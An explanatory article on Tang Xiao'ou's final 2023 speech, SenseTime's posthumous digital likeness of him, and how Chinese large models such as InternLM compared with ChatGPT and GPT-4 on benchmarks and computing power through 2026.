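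A city is difficult for this method because the camera may be high above the rooftops in one picture and close to a wall in the next. A single network of fixed size tends to blur the close views or render the distant ones badly. CityNeRF starts by training a small network on the most distant views. It then adds blocks to the network as it brings in closer views, and each block learns the detail that the earlier ones missed. The idea resembles He's residual learning.

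Lin gave the fuller presentation at another session of the conference, where he launched Intern LandMark (书生·天际), a product based on the method. According to Xinmin Evening News, he used it to twist the square upper storeys of the China Art Museum, a Shanghai landmark, and the audience gasped. The system could also move or remove buildings and change the light or the season.

Lin told the newspaper that CityNeRF came before the work of Google and Carnegie Mellon University. He probably meant Google's Block-NeRF and Carnegie Mellon's Mega-NeRF, and on those two the dates support him:

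| Work | First public version |
|---|---|
| Urban Radiance Fields (Google) | 29 November 2021 |
| CityNeRF (CUHK, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others) | 10 December 2021 |
| Mega-NeRF (Carnegie Mellon) | 20 December 2021 |
| Block-NeRF (Google, Waymo and Berkeley) | 10 February 2022 |

But the lead over Carnegie Mellon was ten days. Research like this takes months, so the groups must have been working at the same time. Google had already published Urban Radiance Fields, which reconstructs street scenes from Street View data, though nothing as large as a city.

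China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023) went further and called CityNeRF the world's first city-level realistic 3D model based on NeRF. Whether that is right depends on what counts as city-level, which China Daily did not define. The 2021 CityNeRF paper used Google Earth views of parts of cities, while Block-NeRF covered a whole neighbourhood of San Francisco with pictures from cars on its streets. CityNeRF was among the first few methods of its kind and may have been the first to aim at whole cities. As with the driving paper, Tang was not an author.

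### "The best of times"

Tang ended with a line from *Song of Youth* (老师好), a 2019 Chinese film about a schoolteacher and his class. He said he had not met his listeners in the best of times, but "having met you, I had the best of times" (CUHK's translation).

环球网 presented this as a declaration of love for Shanghai, while CUHK took it as a tribute to the students and professors he had worked with. The title of the speech supports the first reading. The film supports the second, as does the Chinese word for "you", which is plural and would be a slightly odd way to address a city. Tang had just talked about three former students and a new generation starting out in Shanghai, so he may have meant both. He may also have been playing on the film's Chinese title, which means "Hello, Teacher". Either way, the line is about people he was fond of, and reading a view on AI into it would be a stretch.

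His only other recorded appearance that year was in September, when Rocky Tuan, the head of CUHK, visited him at SenseTime in Shanghai. CUHK published a photograph of the visit but no remark by Tang. He died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023) gave the cause only as "health issues".

### The digital Tang of 2024

Early in 2024, SenseTime showed a video at its annual event in which Tang appeared to give another speech. He talked about the past year and the future, and stopped once for a drink of water. Liu (2024), in *China's SenseTime Shocks Staff as Deceased Founder Shows Up for a Speech*, reported that many employees thought he had recorded it before his death, until he mentioned *Yolo*, a film released that February.

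The speaker was a digital human, a computer-generated likeness of Tang. Zhu reported in *SenseTime founder 'revived' by AI technology* that the company had used SenseAvatar, its SenseNova product for making such videos, and had posted the video on its WeChat account. Luan Qing, a SenseTime manager, told Liu that the team had spent a long time looking for recordings of Tang's voice and had trained the model on clips of three or four seconds each. She credited advances in large language models for the filler words that made the speech sound natural.

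None of this makes the words Tang's. Such a system learns how a person looks and sounds, and can then deliver any text in that person's voice, whether somebody wrote it or a language model generated it. Luan described the "resurrection" as a collective decision by SenseTime, and the company would have had to settle on the words after Tang's death. Even a language model trained on everything he had published could only have produced a guess at what he might have said.

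The likeness was good enough to fool people who had worked for him, so a clip of it could easily pass for a statement by Tang about the future of AI. Anyone quoting the video should attribute the words to SenseTime.

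## Was China behind in large models?

Tang left no recorded view on whether China was behind in large models, but many others in China gave theirs in 2023. China was clearly behind GPT-4, the best American model, throughout the year. Whether it was behind ChatGPT is harder to say, and the best evidence comes from a model that Tang's two institutions built together.

### The argument in 2023

In his Xinmin Evening News column, Gao Yang asked whether China could catch up with the rest of the world, and Shanghai's young AI workers replied, "China will not fall behind!" Gao credited their courage and hard work but did not compare any models. The day before, Wenhui Daily (2023) had reported data from a research centre under the science ministry showing that the United States had the most large models, but that China's count had grown quickly since 2020 and was now growing in step with America's.

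Dong Yuxiao of Tsinghua University, whose group had built some of China's best-known models, was much less cheerful. In *ChatGLM* (2023), a set of slides from July, he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a "generational difference" (代差) in "our" research on large models, presumably meaning China's. By his own timeline, the group's GLM-130B came out 27 months after GPT-3, and he noted that a Stanford University evaluation had found the two about equally accurate. The group's chatbot, ChatGLM, came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, but on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Slides from 2024 by Dong's colleague Tang Jie repeated the line about a generational difference.

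Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, put the gap at about two years. He told the Global Times in May that if GPT-4 scored 100, many Chinese models would score 60 or 70. He called talk of overtaking America an empty slogan for the time being, because the breakthrough had happened there. But he saw no technical barrier that Chinese companies could not cross. He thought their strength was turning technology into products, and they already had products that could include a chatbot, such as Tencent's messaging app WeChat. He thought the gap would be barely noticeable in models built for one industry.

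The newspaper's two other interviewees gave different explanations. Bi Qi, chief expert at China Telecom, thought a shortage of people who could refine the training methods would hurt more than a chip embargo. Ding Lei, who had run data science at the payments company PayPal, thought China had as much talent as America. He attributed OpenAI's lead to giving its engineers more freedom than even Google did.

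Sceptics doubted that there was much to compare. Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, counted 79 Chinese large models with more than a billion parameters by late May. He quoted an entrepreneur who said they were all very similar and not ready to sell. One listed company had complained that a model from an internet giant crashed as soon as it was connected. Lin reported that SenseTime had disclosed only ten or so customers for its large models, most of them not leaders in their fields. His details should be treated with some caution, because the English version of the article attributes one factory project first to SenseTime and then to its rival Megvii. In August, SenseTime said it was customising large models with hundreds of clients.

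At WAIC in July, many speakers doubted that general models were the right thing to race for. Wenhui Daily divided the industry into people who thought ChatGPT might lead to general AI and people who thought AI had to prove useful in particular jobs, and placed most of the speakers in the second group. Tang Daosheng of Tencent said that general models could handle 70% to 80% of the problems in a hundred settings but might not fully satisfy a company in any one of them.

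The same article quotes a remark by Tang Xiao'ou that the two main accounts of his speech leave out. He liked to listen to *xiangsheng*, Chinese comic dialogue, before sleep, and would think, "How could a machine surpass such an interesting soul? I don't believe it." The reporters took this as reassurance for people afraid of AI. The remark compares machines with people and doesn't address how China compared with America.

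### What people meant by "behind"

Much of the disagreement came from different meanings of "behind". Dong compared generations of research, Lin looked for products that customers would pay for, and Bi worried about methods and the people who invent them. It is unclear what Gao's young workers meant by it.

They also disagreed about whether a fast follower would catch up. Zhou thought OpenAI had shown what to do and China would catch up in time. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, disagreed in a July 2024 interview with the publication 36Kr. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often spoke of, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

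### Intern 2.5

Tang's institutions were not behind on images. Intern 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters that handles pictures and text together, came from SenseTime, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and three universities. SenseTime reported that the model classified 90.1% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, the best result for any open-source model. It was also the only model to pass 65 points out of 100 on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures.

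The core of the model also contained a real idea, deformable convolution. An ordinary convolutional network computes each value from a fixed grid of neighbouring points. Intern 2.5's network also learns which points to sample, so they can spread out to follow the shape of an object. The technique came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing in 2017, and one of the technique's inventors worked on the new network.

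Reports give three dates for the release of Intern 2.5: 14 March in Pandaily's *SenseTime Releases Large Multimodal Model amid ChatGPT Boom* (2023), 15 March in SenseTime's English announcement, and 14 April on a Shanghai government website. The April date is only when the site reposted China Daily's *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom* (2023), which puts the launch on a Tuesday, consistent with 14 March. China Daily also repeated SenseTime's description of Intern 2.5 as a "large-language model", which made it sound like an answer to ChatGPT. Intern 2.5 could describe a street scene or find a photograph from a description, but it was not a general chatbot.

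### InternLM against ChatGPT and GPT-4

InternLM, which the laboratory and SenseTime presented with three universities on 7 June 2023, was the real answer to ChatGPT. According to its technical report, *InternLM* (2023), the model has 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), three quarters of them from web pages. The team had little choice but to mix languages, as Bi had advised. Yan, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2023), from the laboratory and Fudan University, estimated that the main kinds of Chinese text they could identify totalled only about 600 billion tokens.

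The team tested InternLM mainly on exams. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects. AGIEval draws on Chinese and American exams, including admission tests for university and law school. C-Eval covers 52 subjects in Chinese, and GAOKAO-Bench uses questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

| Test (score out of 100) | InternLM | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
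| MMLU | 67.2 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval | 49.2 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| C-Eval | 62.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | 65.6 | 51.3 | Not given |

InternLM tied with ChatGPT on MMLU and beat it on the other three benchmarks. It also did better on the English reading and argument sections of the American law school test, so the Chinese questions don't fully explain its lead. On the gaokao part of AGIEval, it beat even GPT-4 in six of nine papers.

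InternLM was very weak at mathematics. It beat ChatGPT on 15 of AGIEval's 21 parts, but five of the six it lost were mathematics and the other was logic puzzles. On competition mathematics problems it scored 4.5, compared with 26.4 for ChatGPT and 35.7 for GPT-4. It scored zero on the gaokao mathematics questions that were not multiple choice.

The team left ChatGPT out of its separate tables for mathematics and code, where it compared InternLM only with weaker models from Google and Meta. It said some of ChatGPT's scores were not public, but GPT-3.5's score of 48.1% on the HumanEval coding test was public. InternLM scored 28.1% on that test, and a version specially trained for code scored 45.7%.

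Zhou's 60 or 70 out of 100 was a fair average, but results varied widely between tests. InternLM got 91% of GPT-4's score on C-Eval and 13% of it on competition mathematics. The team acknowledged "a significant gap from GPT-4" and blamed it partly on the model's short context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. InternLM's window was about 2,000 tokens, while GPT-4's could be 32,000.

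The InternLM models' design choices were sensible, but they followed OpenAI's lead. The team described InternLM's design as similar to the GPT series and used OpenAI's published recipe for turning a language model into an assistant. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes building the successor's vocabulary from 60,004 entries in GPT-4's and 32,397 added Chinese ones.

### Two claims in the press

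City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (2023) described InternLM as the first model in China to process "contexts at a trillion-parameter scale". This is almost certainly a mistranslation. Xinmin Weekly called it the first Chinese model of the 千亿 class, meaning 100 billion parameters, to support a context of 8,000 tokens. The English version turned 100 billion into a trillion and merged the parameter count with the context length.

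City News Service also reported that InternLM beat ChatGPT "in 35 assessments". The claim was about the version upgraded in July, so the June technical report can't be used to check it. The upgrade did improve the model. Besides the longer context, Xinmin Weekly reported that its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 62.9 to 73.2. But City News Service didn't list the 35 tests or say how many InternLM lost, and no list has turned up, so it's unclear how impressive the result was.

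SenseTime's own claim was more careful. In its interim results, SenseTime (2023) called InternLM the first Chinese base model to surpass GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and said that SenseChat 2.0 ran on InternLM. The comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo was fair for exams, but not for mathematics and code in June.

### Why a good exam score can mislead

One of the InternLM team's two exam-testing methods does not require the model to write anything. The tester gives it a question with each possible answer, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, and counts the most probable as its choice. This tests whether the model can recognise a right answer, but a chatbot's users need it to produce answers, explain them and keep track of earlier questions. The team published no test in which people compared InternLM's replies with ChatGPT's.

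Developers can also fit a model to exams without cheating. The InternLM team trained in stages, tested the model along the way, and changed the mix of data or went back if a stage disappointed. If these interim tests resemble the final ones, this process favours whatever raises exam scores. *InternLM - China's Best (Unverified)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the suspicion that the developers had tuned the model for standardised tests, especially Chinese ones. The model's excellent exam results and very poor mathematics fit this, but the writer called it a gut feeling and dropped another claim in the post when a commenter challenged it.

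Small changes to a test can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Yan and colleagues tested a model at five points in its training using two wordings of the same prompt. With one wording, its score fell from 66.5 to 64.7 as training went on, and with the other it rose from 71.55 to 77.09. The InternLM team took ChatGPT's scores from other people's papers, so ChatGPT and InternLM may well have been tested with different wordings. When the team published results for InternLM's successor, it listed ChatGPT's AGIEval score as 39.9, three points lower than in June 2023. InternLM's 14-point lead on GAOKAO-Bench is too big to dismiss as a result of such differences in testing, but a gap of a tenth of a point on MMLU is too small to show which model is better.

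Yan and colleagues, writing from Tang's laboratory, acknowledged the general problem that some models matched ChatGPT on certain tests but still had less knowledge and weaker reasoning. They cited Berkeley research which found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned the form of its answers, and that this was enough to earn good scores.

Outsiders could not check any of this on the full model in June. The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models* noted that the team had released only documents. The team later gave away a version with 7 billion parameters, which was useful to researchers, but testing it could not confirm the scores of a model 15 times its size.

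### Chips and computing power

InternLM needed surprisingly little computing power. The team reported that each of 1,024 graphics processors working together handled 203.6 tokens a second. At that speed, processing 1.6 trillion tokens would take about 89 days. SenseTime said in August 2023 that it had put around 10,000 processors into language models, nearly ten times as many.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 20 times as many as InternLM. All 10,000 of SenseTime's language processors, running at InternLM's speed, would have needed about six months to do this. That was possible in theory, but it would have left no capacity for failed attempts or other work.

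US export controls made it difficult to buy more chips. After the 2022 restrictions on the A100, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a similar chip with slower connections between chips. It later sold them the H800, a similarly slowed version of its next chip, the H100. Lin reported that Chinese developers mostly trained on these two, and that prices for training chips had risen by more than 25% in the first half of 2023. The US government banned exports of both to China that October.

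Chinese chips were not yet a substitute. Zhang Xin, co-founder of a computing company, told Lin that nobody had managed to train a large model on commercial Chinese chips. This was slightly overstated, because Dong's group had used Huawei's Ascend 910 to train a programming model with 13 billion parameters, though that is only an eighth of InternLM's size.

The controls probably explain little of the gap in 2023, since GPT-4 was already finished and SenseTime had bought most of its processors earlier. They mattered more later, though they did not stop Chinese developers from improving. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and designed its software around their slow connections. But Liang had told 36Kr that summer that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so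 a shortage limits more than training. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.

### How the gap has moved since

By January 2024, a Chinese model had roughly matched ChatGPT but was still far behind GPT-4. Liu Xiaojie (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*, reported the launch that month of InternLM2, whose 20-billion-parameter version had a fifth of the original InternLM's parameters. It scored 67.7 on MMLU, compared with 69.1 for ChatGPT and 83.0 for GPT-4. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024) still described GPT-4 as the benchmark for everyone else.

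Then the scores converged quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU at 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 and 0.3 a year later. On HumanEval it fell from 31.6 points to 3.7. Part of this convergence is an illusion, because the best models were nearing the maximum score, as face recognition systems had on LFW in 2014. But the gap also shrank on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

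The gap was larger on harder tests. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The center is hardly neutral about Chinese competition, but InternLM had shown the same pattern two years earlier, doing well on exams and worse on long, difficult work.

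Epoch AI's measure is probably the most useful, because it combines many benchmarks and expresses the gap in time. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. Zhou's estimate of two years was therefore too pessimistic, at least for benchmark scores. American developers still usually came first, though. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its version, R1, only four months later. DeepSeek was following OpenAI, but it gave other researchers something new by publishing its method and letting anyone download the model, which OpenAI had not done.

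Tang's old laboratory has also released its models openly. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) reported the release of Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, divided among 512 "experts", or sections of the network. It uses only eight of these at a time, with about 22 billion parameters in total, so each token passes through about a fifth as many parameters as in the InternLM of 2023.

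In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. China is therefore ahead for companies that want to run a model on their own computers and adapt it to their own work. It is still behind for anyone who needs the most capable model available, because the best American models, which are closed, are some months ahead.
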